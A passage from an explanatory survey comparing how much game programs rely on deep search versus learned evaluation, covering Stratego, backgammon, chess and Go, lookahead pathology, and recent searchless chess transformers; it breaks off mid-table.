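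### Stratego and hidden information

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10 × 10 board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players see the rank of an opposing piece only when it fights one of theirs. A player has roughly 20 legal moves per turn, fewer than in chess, but there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements of the pieces.

Hidden information makes it hard to define looking ahead in Stratego. A chess program can work out which positions follow from the current one, but a Stratego program can only work out which current positions are possible, and their probabilities depend on how the opponent plays. Suppose an unknown piece moves next to a player's captain. Attacking it gains 1 point if it is a weak scout moved there as a bluff, and loses 4 if it is the powerful marshal. If the opponent makes this move equally often with both pieces, the attack is worth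 (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 points. If nine out of ten such moves are bluffs, it is worth +0.5. The visible board and the attack are the same in both cases, so searching from the board alone cannot determine whether to attack.

If a program searched each possible arrangement separately and averaged the results, it would wrongly assume that the player knows where everything is and can choose a different plan for each arrangement. It would also assign no value to bluffing or gathering information. Poker programs solve this by reasoning about every hand that a player could hold. That is practical in Texas hold'em, which has 1,326 possible hands, but Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the computation required grows with the amount of hidden information.

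DeepMind's DeepNash, from 2022, avoided the problem by not searching. It chose moves directly with a policy network, which gives a probability for each move and was trained through self-play. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon and ranked among the site's top three players. Sokota and colleagues, who developed a rival program, argue that these results overstate DeepNash's strength, because most strong players had left the site by then. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met. It probably played at expert level, but below the best humans.

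Their own program, Ataraxos, does search. In 2025 it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships, and finished with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. It chooses a move as follows:

1. A second network, trained on self-play games, guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. The program samples many possible arrangements from it.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays on from these arrangements, with the policy network choosing the moves for both sides. It stops after 40 plies, estimates the result and averages the estimates.
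3. It raises the probability of moves with better averages, with a penalty for departing too far from the policy network. It then picks a move at random according to the new probabilities, which makes it harder to predict.

These are truncated rollouts, much like those that Tesauro and Galperin gave TD-Gammon, and not a 40-ply search. The table shows what they added.

| Depth of rollouts | Number of rollouts | Seconds per move | Elo rating |
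|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 0.004 | 2095 |
| 10 plies | 200 | 0.26 | 2169 |
| 10 plies | 1,000 | 0.46 | 2189 |
| 40 plies | 200 | 0.50 | 2189 |
| 40 plies | 1,000 | 1.26 | 2218 |

The full search added 123 points, and the shortest search added 74. Extending the rollouts from 10 plies to 40 added 20 to 29 points, which is within the margin of error. The full search took about 300 times as long as the network alone, so each doubling of time added about 15 points on average.

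Search could also make the program weaker. When the developers removed the penalty for departing from the policy network, the program's rating fell to 1733, far below that of the network without search. The rollouts assume that the opponent plays like the network, so the program had learned to exploit habits that other opponents do not have.

The network was probably strong enough to beat Niemeijer without search. His result against the full program puts him about 300 Elo points behind it. Without the 123 points from search, the network would still be expected to score about 74%, although 20 games give only a rough estimate and Elo ratings are less reliable in Stratego. Barrage, a shorter version with eight pieces a side, provides more direct evidence. The network alone beat Niemeijer at Barrage by 26 wins to 21 with 3 draws, and also beat the players ranked third and fourth in the world.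 With search, it beat Niemeijer by 31 to 14 with 5 draws. The improvement could be due to chance, but he had already had 50 games to study its style.

### The games compared

Checkers and Othello programs relied on deep search, as Deep Blue did in chess, while the Stratego programs got most of their strength from training, like TD-Gammon in backgammon. The number of legal moves does not explain this difference, since Stratego has fewer than chess. The table marks which depths are nominal.

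| Game | Branching factor | Program | Lookahead depth | Evaluation | Result against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 3 | Chinook, 1992 and 1994 | At least 19 plies (nominal) | Hand-tuned features and endgame databases | Lost to Tinsley 4–2 with 33 draws; drew all six games of the unfinished rematch |
| Othello | 10 | Logistello, 1997 | About 12 plies, or 17 to 19 in selected lines (estimated, nominal) | Learned pattern weights | Beat Murakami 6–0 |
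| Chess | 35 | Deep Blue, 1997 | 12 plies (nominal) | Hand-made, about 8,000 patterns | Beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 |
| Go | 250 | Zen and Crazy Stone, 2012–13 | No single depth | Rollouts | Beat professionals with four-stone handicaps |
| Backgammon | 20 for a known roll, then 420 per ply | TD-Gammon, 1991–98 | 1 ply, later 2 or 3 (nominal) | Learned network | Close to the best players |
| Stratego | About 20, with hidden pieces | DeepNash, 2022 | No search | Learned network | Won 42 of 50 games online |
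| Stratego | About 20, with hidden pieces | Ataraxos, 2025 | 1 ply, scored by 40-ply rollouts | Learned networks | Beat Niemeijer 15–1 with 4 draws |

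## Why does chess reward deep search more than backgammon does?

TD-Gammon was a strong player at one ply, while chess programs needed about a dozen plies to match the best humans. Researchers have suggested several reasons for the difference. In backgammon, searching through dice rolls takes a lot of computation, a network's errors cancel when it compares similar plays, values change gradually from one position to the next, and human opponents don't look far ahead themselves. The gradual change in values seems to matter most. In chess, one overlooked move can turn a winning position into a lost one, and a program usually has to search to find that move.

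### The cost of a ply

Each extra ply in backgammon multiplies the number of positions by about 420, compared with 35 in chess. Forward pruning also helps less because, as Baxter and colleagues point out, the dice set a lower limit on the branching factor. A program can ignore bad plays but not unlucky rolls, so even if it considered only one play for each roll, the number of positions would grow by a factor of 21 per ply, compared with less than 2 in modern chess programs.

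The amount of computation deep search requires explains why TD-Gammon searched only one to three plies, but not why it played well. Deep search also required too much computation in Go, and Go programs stayed far below the best humans for decades. The amount of computation also doesn't explain why an extra ply helped more in chess than in backgammon in matches at fixed depth, where each program takes as long as it needs. A 12-ply copy of Fritz scored 62% against an 11-ply copy, but two-ply GNU Backgammon won only 50.9% of its games against a one-ply copy.

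Luck makes that contrast look larger than it is, because even a much better backgammon player loses many games. GNU's second ply added 0.9 percentage points, which is worth about 30 rating points on an internet server by the conversion Tesauro used in his reply to Pollack and Blair. On that server, 400 to 550 points separate an average player from a world-class one, so the second ply covered 5 to 8% of that distance. Fritz's twelfth ply added 84 points, about 7% of the distance from a 1650-rated club player to Kasparov at his peak.

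The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the games differ more in how well a program plays before it searches than in how much a late ply adds. GNU played at roughly expert level at one ply, whereas Houdini needed 14 or 15 plies to reach grandmaster strength.

### Errors that cancel

According to Tesauro, TD-Gammon's equity estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, although master-level play often depends on much smaller differences. He explained how the program could still rank plays well by distinguishing absolute from relative error. All the plays it compares start from the same position and change it only slightly, so the network receives similar inputs for each. If it overrates one resulting position by a tenth of a point, it probably overrates the others by about as much, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

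Suppose one play is better than another by 0.02 points, and the network's error on each has a standard deviation of 0.1. If ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the error in the *difference* between the scores has a standard deviation of

0.1 × √(2(1 − ρ)).

If the errors are normally distributed, the network ranks the two plays correctly this often:

| Correlation between the errors | Standard deviation of the error in the difference | Correct rankings |
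|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.141 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 58% |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 67% |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 92% |

If its errors are independent, the network does little better than chance. Even with a correlation of 0.9, it is wrong a third of the time, so correlated errors can explain master-level play only if they are almost identical.

TD-Gammon and GNU Backgammon made doubling mistakes because their equity estimates were wrong. This fits this explanation, since a doubling decision has no other error to offset the one in the estimate.

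Errors can also cancel in chess. In *Search versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko studied the endgame in which White has a king and rook against a lone king. They had a database with the exact number of moves to checkmate for each of 28,056 positions. They added random errors to these numbers, ran minimax searches of up to 32 plies using the altered numbers, and compared the resulting scores with the correct ones.

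Search did little to improve the uncorrected scores and often made them worse, because it made White's positions look better than they were. White always picks the move with the lowest estimated number of moves to mate, and that move's error is often negative. If two moves both lead to mate in 10 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the lower of the two estimates averages about 9.4. This shifted nearly all the scores by a similar amount, so the order of the moves stayed mostly intact. After Sadikov and colleagues corrected for the shift, the searched scores were more accurate than the original ones. White's play also improved with depth up to a point, provided the original errors had a standard deviation below about three moves.

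In chess, too, the positions a player can reach in one move look alike. Ghory (2004), in *Reinforcement learning in board games*, compared games by how much these positions differ from each other. He rated chess and backgammon about the same, low to medium, because a typical move in either game changes only a few squares or points. For a network's errors to cancel, however, the positions must also be similar in value. In chess they often aren't, so a network can't rely on this cancellation to play well at one ply.

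### One move can reverse a chess position

Tesauro argued that the dice make backgammon positions easier to evaluate. A backgammon position's true value is an average over many possible futures, so a small change on the board usually changes the value only slightly. With perfect play, a chess position is won, drawn or lost, and moving one piece by one square can change the result.

Légal's mate, an old opening trap, shows how badly a static score can go wrong. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 3.Bc4 Bg4 4.Nc3 g6, White captures a pawn with 5.Nxe5, which allows Black's bishop to take the white queen. If Black takes it, White has only a pawn in return and is about eight points behind in material. But White then checks with the bishop (6.Bxf7+), Black's king has only one legal move (6...Ke7), and White's other knight gives checkmate (7.Nd5). Black has to search four plies to see that taking the queen loses.

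A small change to the position makes White's capture a mistake. If Black plays 4...Nc6 instead of 4...g6, that knight can recapture on e5, and White has given up a knight for a pawn. To judge the capture correctly without searching, an evaluation function would have to account for how all these pieces interact.

Backgammon has jumps in value too, but the dice limit their size. If nothing is in the way, the opponent can hit a checker six points away with 17 of the 36 rolls, but can hit one seven points away with only 6. Suppose a position is worth −0.4 after a hit and +0.3 otherwise. Moving the checker from six points away to seven raises the position's value by about 0.21. That is a lot in backgammon, but a program can work it out by counting rolls, as BKG did, without searching replies.

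In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) tried to measure how often a single move decides a chess game. They collected positions 10 and 36 plies into games, about 20,000 for each histogram they drew. In some games both sides moved at random, and in others they chose randomly among Stockfish's top three moves. A 20-ply Stockfish search then determined which side was winning in each position and how many of the alternatives to the best move would change that. In about 40 to 50% of the positions, more than nine-tenths of the alternatives would change which side was winning. Stockfish's static scores also overlapped a good deal between won and lost positions, especially in the games with better play.

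The figure probably overstates how sharp chess is, because the method ignores draws. It counts a position as won if Stockfish gives the player any advantage, so a move that takes the score from +0.1 to −0.1 pawns counts as a reversal. Later in the game, the positions mostly fell into two groups, one where almost every alternative move changed the result and another where almost none did. Chess therefore seems to have long quiet stretches as well as positions where only one move preserves the result.

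*On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) examines "shallow traps", positions in which the opponent can force a win within a few moves. These were surprisingly common in chess, even in grandmaster games, but unlikely in Go. Full-width minimax search finds them because it examines every reply. The standard form of Monte Carlo tree search missed them and spent much of its time exploring far deeper lines than necessary. This helps to explain why Monte Carlo tree search worked so well in Go while minimax still dominated chess.

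Baxter and colleagues' chess program, KnightCap, shows that in chess, search is harder to replace than a good evaluation function. KnightCap's evaluation function initially counted only material, but the program still had a rating of about 1650 on an internet chess server because its search prevented short-term tactical mistakes. Temporal-difference learning then raised its rating to 2150 in 308 games.

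A later version of KnightCap used 5,872 evaluation features and easily beat the chess program Crafty when Crafty searched no deeper. But faster programs that searched deeper routinely beat it badly. Baxter and colleagues doubted that a better evaluation function could fix this, since it would have to predict tactics from the position alone.

The lack of dice also made a good evaluation function harder to learn in chess, because self-play produced many nearly identical games. After learning from 600 games against itself, KnightCap scored only 11% against the version that had learned from internet opponents. Tesauro also pointed out that simple rules work better in backgammon than in chess. A function that gives a fixed value to each checker on each point already plays better than a typical human beginner, whereas the value of a chess piece depends more on where the other pieces are.

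Ghory gave more weight to the number of possible positions, which is far larger in chess, and suggested that temporal-difference learning would work in chess with enough training. But the number of positions can't by itself explain how deeply programs had to search. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, close to Tesauro's figure of over 10^20 for backgammon, yet the checkers program Chinook searched at least 19 plies. Chinook's evaluation function was hand-made, though, so a trained network might not have needed to search as deeply.

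Some backgammon positions do require foresight. Tesauro and Sejnowski describe one in which White is far behind and can hit an exposed black checker with a roll of 6-5. A person can see that White probably won't get another chance, and that without the hit White will almost certainly lose the race that follows. Their network scored the hit at 0.95 out of 1, lower than the 0.98 it gave a quiet play that improved White's home board.

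Marking the quiet play as bad in this one position did not help, because the network's training data included many similar plays with high scores. The network needed about 20 specially made examples of this kind of position. An evaluation function can therefore learn some of what search would reveal, if the same danger occurs in positions that look alike.

### What averaging over the dice does

Dice also reduce the importance of events further ahead. In chess, losing a queen in ten plies matters as much as losing it now if every move in between is forced. In backgammon, a distant loss usually depends on several rolls. Suppose a play will lose two points only if the opponent rolls a particular number on each of the next few turns. The chance of rolling a given number with two dice is 11/36, so the expected loss is 0.61 points if it takes one such roll, 0.19 if it takes two and 0.06 if it takes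 three. The third roll comes at ply 6. A program that stops searching before then makes only a small error, whereas a chess program that stops one ply before losing its queen misjudges the position by the queen's full value.

If this were the main reason, the benefit of each extra ply should shrink quickly. It does in absolute terms, but less clearly as a share of the remaining error. In Depreli's 2012 comparison, a fifth ply still removed about a quarter of the points that GNU and eXtreme Gammon lost at four plies. An average can also hide large changes in individual positions, such as the hit with a roll of 6-2 whose score fell by 0.18 points when eXtreme Gammon searched a third ply. Averaging probably helps shallow programs, but its effect is hard to separate from that of smoothness because the dice cause both.

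Averaging over the opponent's 21 rolls also makes random errors in the network's scores about 4.4 times smaller, though it doesn't remove errors that the positions share. Minimax carries a single score, including any error, from the end of a line back up the tree without averaging, and it tends to choose scores that are too high for the side to move.

### When deeper search makes decisions worse

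Such errors can accumulate until deeper search does more harm than good. In the early 1980s, Dana Nau and Don Beal independently found this effect, called lookahead pathology, in a large class of artificial games.

*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) demonstrated the pathology with a game that Judea Pearl had designed for studying the efficiency of search. The board is a large grid, and each square holds a 1 or a 0 at random. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half. The other does the same horizontally, and they take turns until one square remains. The player who moves last wins if that square holds a 1. About 38% of the squares start as 1s, which gives both players a reasonable chance. The evaluation function counts the remaining 1s, and a higher count is better for the player who moves last.

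Nau then changed how the squares get their values. In his "incremental" game, each possible move in the tree is worth +1 or −1 at random, and a square holds a 1 if the moves leading to it add up to more than zero. Positions that share most of their history therefore tend to have similar values, whereas neighboring positions in Pearl's game have unrelated values.

The table shows how often minimax chose the winning move with 14 moves left, in positions where one of the two available moves won and the other lost. The figures for Pearl's game were calculated, and those for the incremental game come from 3,200 simulated games.

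| Lookahead depth | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 3 | 58.6% | 91.8% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 93.6% |
| 10 | 54.2% | 97.3% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

In Pearl's game, a 12-ply search was no better than guessing, although one more ply would have solved the position. A one-ply search chose correctly 60% of the time with 14 moves left and 95% with three left, so the evaluation function wasn't getting worse toward the end. Deeper search therefore doesn't always help, even though it scores positions closer to the end of the game.

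*Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) gives simple formulas for how evaluation errors spread. For example, a player might have two moves and an evaluation function that mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, 10% of the time.

- If both moves lose, one mistake is enough to make the position look won. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9² = 19%.
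- If both moves win, the position looks lost only if both scores are wrong, which has a chance of 0.1² = 1%.
- If one wins and the other loses, the position looks lost only if the winning move gets the wrong score and the losing move the right one. The chance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%.

The searched score is therefore less reliable than a direct evaluation only when every move loses. Repeating the calculation at each ply shows why the arrangement of wins and losses matters. Suppose a player has one winning move and one losing move, and guesses if they look equally good. In the first kind of tree below, every later position that is won for the side to move also has exactly one winning move. In the second, nothing either side does after the first move can change the result.

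| Lookahead depth | Correct choices if one move decides at every turn | Correct choices if only the first move matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 86% | 90% |
| 3 | 83% | 97% |

Most researchers think real games avoid pathology because neighboring positions tend to have similar values, as in Nau's incremental game. A strong chess position, for example, usually leads to other strong positions. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary of later work, pathology is worst when players have many moves to choose from, neighboring positions have unrelated values, and the evaluation function gives only a few different scores.

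This seems to conflict with the evidence that a single chess move can reverse the result. Sadikov and colleagues recount that Pearl himself raised this objection. He argued that a player who tries hard enough can spoil almost any chess position, so neighboring positions aren't similar enough to explain why search works. He thought search worked because chess is full of traps and blunders that end the game early. Scores just before such an ending are very reliable, and a deeper search finds more of them.

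Pearl's explanation fits chess well. When a chess position changes from won to lost, a checkmate or the loss of a piece often follows within a few plies, and even a crude evaluation function can recognize it. In Pearl's game, a bad choice may leave no visible sign until the last few moves. Deep search helps most when something important can't be seen in the current position but becomes obvious soon afterward. But Sadikov and colleagues found that search made their endgame scores less accurate even with traps and similar neighbors present. They concluded that earlier researchers had missed the benefit of search because of the shared shift in the scores.

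*Why Minimax Works* gives another explanation, which doesn't require neighboring positions to be similar. If positions have real-number scores instead of just "win" or "loss", the scores tend to be further apart deeper in the tree. More positions there are clearly good or clearly bad, so an error of a given size is less likely to change which side seems to be ahead.

Pathology, in which deeper search leads to worse decisions, also occurs in some real games. In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues found examples in two chess endgames, the African board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, 5.5 to 9.2% of the chess endgame positions were pathological, although deeper search still helped overall. In a version of kalah with enough available moves, search was pathological throughout the game.

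More search can also, in theory, lead Monte Carlo tree search to worse decisions. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this can happen even with a perfect evaluation function, using artificial games in which every inferior move in a won position loses. With 1,000 simulations, their proof requires the constant that controls exploration to be about 8,500, while programs normally use values around 1. In their experiments, more search also led to worse decisions in a range of these games.

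### Are people just easier to match at backgammon?

Baxter and colleagues suggested another reason for TD-Gammon's success: "shallow search is good enough against humans". This could mean that deeper search gains little in backgammon, but they doubted that because a third ply had improved TD-Gammon. It could also mean that people can't search deeply in backgammon, so TD-Gammon was competing only with other shallow searchers. They knew of no psychological studies of how far backgammon players look ahead, but thought the dice would make it hard to see more than one or two plies. Tesauro and Sejnowski had made the same estimate.

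Psychologists have studied chess players much more than backgammon players. In the 1930s and 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. Grandmasters found better moves than weaker players but did not seem to search much deeper, which suggested that they recognized good moves from experience. Some later studies did find that stronger players searched deeper.

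Whether experts plan further ahead than beginners remained an open question for decades, partly because chess is too complex for researchers to measure planning depth precisely. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a simpler game, in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted a computer model of search to people's moves to estimate how far ahead each person planned. Better players planned further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a large set of mobile app games. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, describe the study as contributing to an important debate over whether expertise comes mostly from pattern recognition or from search, and note that the game is relatively simple. The game also has no dice, so the study doesn't show whether backgammon experts plan further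 ahead than beginners.

These studies give the weak-opposition argument some support. If skill at a game depends partly on looking ahead, and dice prevent people from doing so, a program that evaluates positions well can beat people more easily at backgammon than at chess. A chess program that searched only one ply would lose pieces to simple tactics that most club players can see.

Chess programs now play far better than the world's best players, so human play was well short of the best possible in chess too. Yet a program needed many plies or a much better evaluation function to match human players.

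Rollouts provide a standard for backgammon play that doesn't depend on human opponents. In Depreli's comparison, eXtreme Gammon 2 lost only about 0.03 points per game at three plies. Even if the rollouts missed some of its errors, its play seems to be close to the best anyone can currently measure, so weak human opponents can't be the main reason shallow search works in backgammon.

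## Can a trained network replace search in chess and Go?

After TD-Gammon, researchers tried its learning method on chess, Go and Othello, but the results were disappointing. Baxter and colleagues thought tactics were the main obstacle, because spotting them seemed to require deep search, and the neural networks of the time were too slow for that. Two projects in the late 1990s therefore kept the search and used temporal-difference learning only to set the weights of a simple evaluation function.

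### Learning from the end of the search

In *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*, Smith (1999) had a program learn the values of the chess pieces by playing itself. In matches, the learned values did at least as well as those in beginners' books. The method also worked in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess that has no standard set of piece values. The program needed deep search to play well, but not during training.

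Baxter and colleagues' program, KnightCap, learned many more weights, using a method called TDLeaf(λ). TD-Gammon's rule works badly in chess if the position is in the middle of an exchange, because a static score may count a piece that the opponent is about to recapture. A searching program never relies on the static score of such a position. It relies on the score of the leaf, the position at the end of the line that the search considers best for both sides. TDLeaf therefore trains on the leaves:

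1. At each move, KnightCap searches as usual and records the leaf and its score.
2. After the game, it compares each leaf's score with the score of the leaf it found a move later.
3. It changes the weights to bring the earlier score closer to the later one. The changes depend on the features of the leaf, not on those of the position on the board.

Suppose one search ends in a leaf scored at +0.25, about a pawn ahead on KnightCap's scale from −1 to +1, and the next ends in a leaf scored at +0.05. KnightCap then reduces the weights of the features that made the first leaf look good. A rise in the score might come from an opponent's blunder, so to avoid learning to expect mistakes, KnightCap ignores increases unless it predicted the opponent's move.

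KnightCap gained 500 rating points in 308 games by training on the leaves of its search. A version that also chose its moves by search, but trained on the positions on the board, gained only 200 points in about as many games. The starting weights also mattered. KnightCap began with sensible piece values. When Baxter and colleagues instead set every weight to the value of a pawn, it started at a rating of about 1250 and had reached only 1550 after more than 1,000 games.

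KnightCap later gained an opening book and reached a rating of 2400 to 2500 on another server. It still lost badly to programs that searched deeper, so its developers expected more from a program that could learn which lines to search.

### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned which lines to search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its single neural network, which has two outputs. The policy output gives a probability *p* for each legal move, and the value output *v* estimates the result of the game. In the program's Monte Carlo tree search, the policy output guides the search toward promising moves, and the value output replaces the rollouts that earlier Go programs used.

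At each position in the tree, the program adds a bonus to each move's average score so far and follows the move with the highest total. The bonus is proportional to *p*/(1 + *n*), where *p* is the probability the network gives the move and *n* is the number of times the program has tried it. If the network gives one move a probability of 40% and another 1%, and both have the same average score, the program tries the first move 39 times before the bonuses are equal. It therefore spends little time on most legal moves.

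The search then trains the network. After 1,600 simulations, the moves that the program tried most often are usually better than the network's first choices, because the search has followed them up. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search tries them 400, 1,120 and 80 times. The shares of the search are 25%, 70% and 5%, and these become the network's new targets. The target for the value output is the result of the game, *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training reduces

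(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²,

where π is a move's share of the search, the sum runs over all legal moves, and the last term keeps the network's weights, θ, small. In the example, the middle term starts at 1.09 and would fall to 0.75 if the network matched the search exactly. The improved network then guides better searches, which provide better targets.

TD-Gammon trained at one ply, without a deeper search to learn from. In AlphaGo Zero, search produced the policy targets directly and also chose the moves that led to the game results. The program played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days of training, using 1,600 search simulations per move.

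Silver and colleagues trained a larger version for 40 days, then ran a tournament with five seconds per move. They also entered the network on its own, playing the move with the highest probability.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
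| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 rating points. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, but nobody can measure that directly, and the estimate depends on results involving players rated between the two. Even without search, the network was only 89 points behind AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 graphics processors, and would be expected to score 37% against it. But it would be expected to score only about 2% against AlphaGo Lee, so in 2017 the network could not replace search at the level of the best human players.

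Two other findings resemble those from TD-Gammon. A network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but played much worse. Tesauro had found a similar result with networks that imitated an expert. AlphaGo Zero also learned to read ladders, long forced sequences of captures that can cross the whole board, only late in training, though human beginners learn them early. TD-Gammon, too, was better at judgment than at calculation.

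### AlphaZero

DeepMind applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second in chess, while Stockfish searched about 70 million. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. A slow neural network could therefore work with search, provided it also chose which lines to search.

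AlphaZero still needed search to play at its best. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested a 2020 version in three ways. It was rated 1777 when it played the move to which its policy output gave the highest probability. It was rated 1992 when it used its value output to score the position after each legal move and chose the best. When it searched with 400 simulations per move, its rating was 2470.

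Scoring the position after each legal move is how TD-Gammon played at one ply. Researchers call both ways of using the network "searchless" because neither builds a tree, but the value method looks one ply ahead and needs about 30 evaluations per move, while the other method needs one.

### A network trained on Stockfish's scores

Networks inside chess programs have to be fast, which limits their size. Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how strong a chess network could become if it was designed from the start to play without search. They used a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with 270 million parameters (adjustable weights).

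They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position for a twentieth of a second. This gave 15.3 billion scores. They converted each one into a winning chance with the formula

win % = 100 / (1 + *e*^(−0.00368 × *s*)),

where *s* is Stockfish's score in hundredths of a pawn. A lead of one pawn gives 59%, and a lead of nine gives 96%. The network receives a position and a candidate move, and estimates how likely the winning chance is to fall into each of 128 equal ranges. During play, it does this for every legal move and chooses the one with the highest average.

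In 174 blitz games against people on Lichess, the network earned a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Its rating was only 2299 after 228 games played almost entirely against programs. They suggest three reasons for the difference:

- People often resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes escape.
- People and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be on the same scale.
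- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs punish more reliably.

"Grandmaster" is probably too strong a word for these networks. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer "master" in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. They point out that online ratings run well above those from tournaments with a physical board, and that nobody has tested any of these networks in long games. Fast games also favor a player that doesn't need time to calculate.

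Memorization does not explain the result, because almost every game soon reaches positions that are not in the network's training data. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, though only 1.3% of the puzzles' starting positions were in that data. AlphaZero with 400 simulations solved 95.6%.

Ruoss and colleagues tested their design choices on a smaller network with about 9 million parameters. The table shows the share of 1,000 puzzles it solved. Differences of one or two percentage points could be due to chance.

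| Choice | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| What the network learns to predict | Value of each move 83.3%, value of the position 77.5%, best move only 65.7% |
| Number of layers, with total size unchanged | 2 layers 54.7%, 4 layers 40.5%, 8 layers 79.5%, 16 layers 81.3%, 32 layers 79.5% |
| Stockfish's time per score in the training data | 0.05 seconds 84.0%, 0.1 seconds 85.4%, 0.2 seconds 84.3%, 0.5 seconds 83.3% |
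| Repeated positions in the training data | Removed 83.3%, kept 49.9% |

Predicting the value of each move worked best, mainly because it provides about 30 times as much training data from the same games. When each network learned from 40 million examples, predicting the value of positions worked just as well, and both beat predicting the best move by more than 250 Elo points. A label that gives only the best move doesn't show how bad the others are. Giving Stockfish ten times as long to score the moves did not help, so the quality of its scores was not limiting this small network. Larger networks and more games did help.

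The network has two failings because it has no search and no memory of the game. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network's input is only the current position, so it cannot detect that a repetition is coming. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that treats a move as a draw if it would complete the repetition, but the program still cannot plan to avoid being forced into one.

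The other weakness appears when the network is winning easily. The training data gave every forced mate a winning chance of 100%, whether it took two moves or ten, so the network may start one mating plan, switch to another on the next move, and never finish the game. In one example, it could have forced mate in three but chose a move that forced mate in five. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever all of them had a winning chance above 99%. The rating of 2895 therefore includes some help from search in positions that were already won.

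### Has the search moved into the teacher?

One could object that this network copies the results of search rather than replacing it. It was trained on scores that Stockfish produced by searching, which took the equivalent of 24 years on a single processor. The network is also weaker than Stockfish. It is rated 2299, while Stockfish is rated 2711 on the same scale when given a twentieth of a second per legal move, as it was for the training data. The network would be expected to score less than 9% against it.

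The objection does not change how much lookahead the finished network needs. During play, the network evaluates each move once, in positions Stockfish never scored for it, and still plays far better than most people. But the objection matters to the comparison with TD-Gammon, which became strong without deep search in either play or training. Miłosz and colleagues note that every strong searchless chess network so far learned by imitating a stronger and slower teacher.

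They also tested training without such a teacher. They started with a network that had already learned from search and had it play itself without searching. After each move, they compared the network's estimate of its chances with its estimate one ply later, as TD-Gammon did, and made the network more likely to choose moves that improved the estimate. After 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8. That gain may be slightly too high because they picked the best of many versions.

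As with KnightCap, self-play without dice produced repetitive games. Miłosz and colleagues prevented this by penalizing the network for abandoning moves that the original network rated as promising. Without this or a similar penalty, the network played the same four opening plies with 99.9% probability.

The experiment shows that a chess network can improve a little through self-play without search, but not that it could reach that level starting from random play, as TD-Gammon did in backgammon.

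### Leela's networks without search

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, now has networks that play better without search than the one trained on Stockfish's scores. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Leela's networks learn from the program's own searches and game results, as AlphaZero's did.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter transformer on games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. The transformer represents each of the 64 squares separately and learns which squares are relevant to each other. Opposite corners of the board, for example, are far apart, but a bishop can move between them along a diagonal.

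| Network | How it chooses a move | Elo rating | Puzzles solved | Computation per move (billions of operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer | Policy | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Chessformer | Value after each move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest | Value of each move | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Older Leela network | Policy | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
| Older Leela network | Value after each move | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 |

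The ratings have a margin of error of about 40 points. Their scale is tied to the 2299 rating that Ruoss and colleagues' network earned against programs, so they are a poor guide to strength against people. Chessformer, using its policy alone, did at least as well as that network with less than a fiftieth of the computation. Much of the recent progress in searchless chess has therefore come from better design rather than larger networks.

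Chessformer's remaining weakness is long forced sequences. Miłosz and colleagues tested the policy on forced mates from Lichess, where the network had to find, at every turn, a move that preserved the mate.

| Forced mate in | Plies a full search needs | Solved by the network alone |
|---|---|---|
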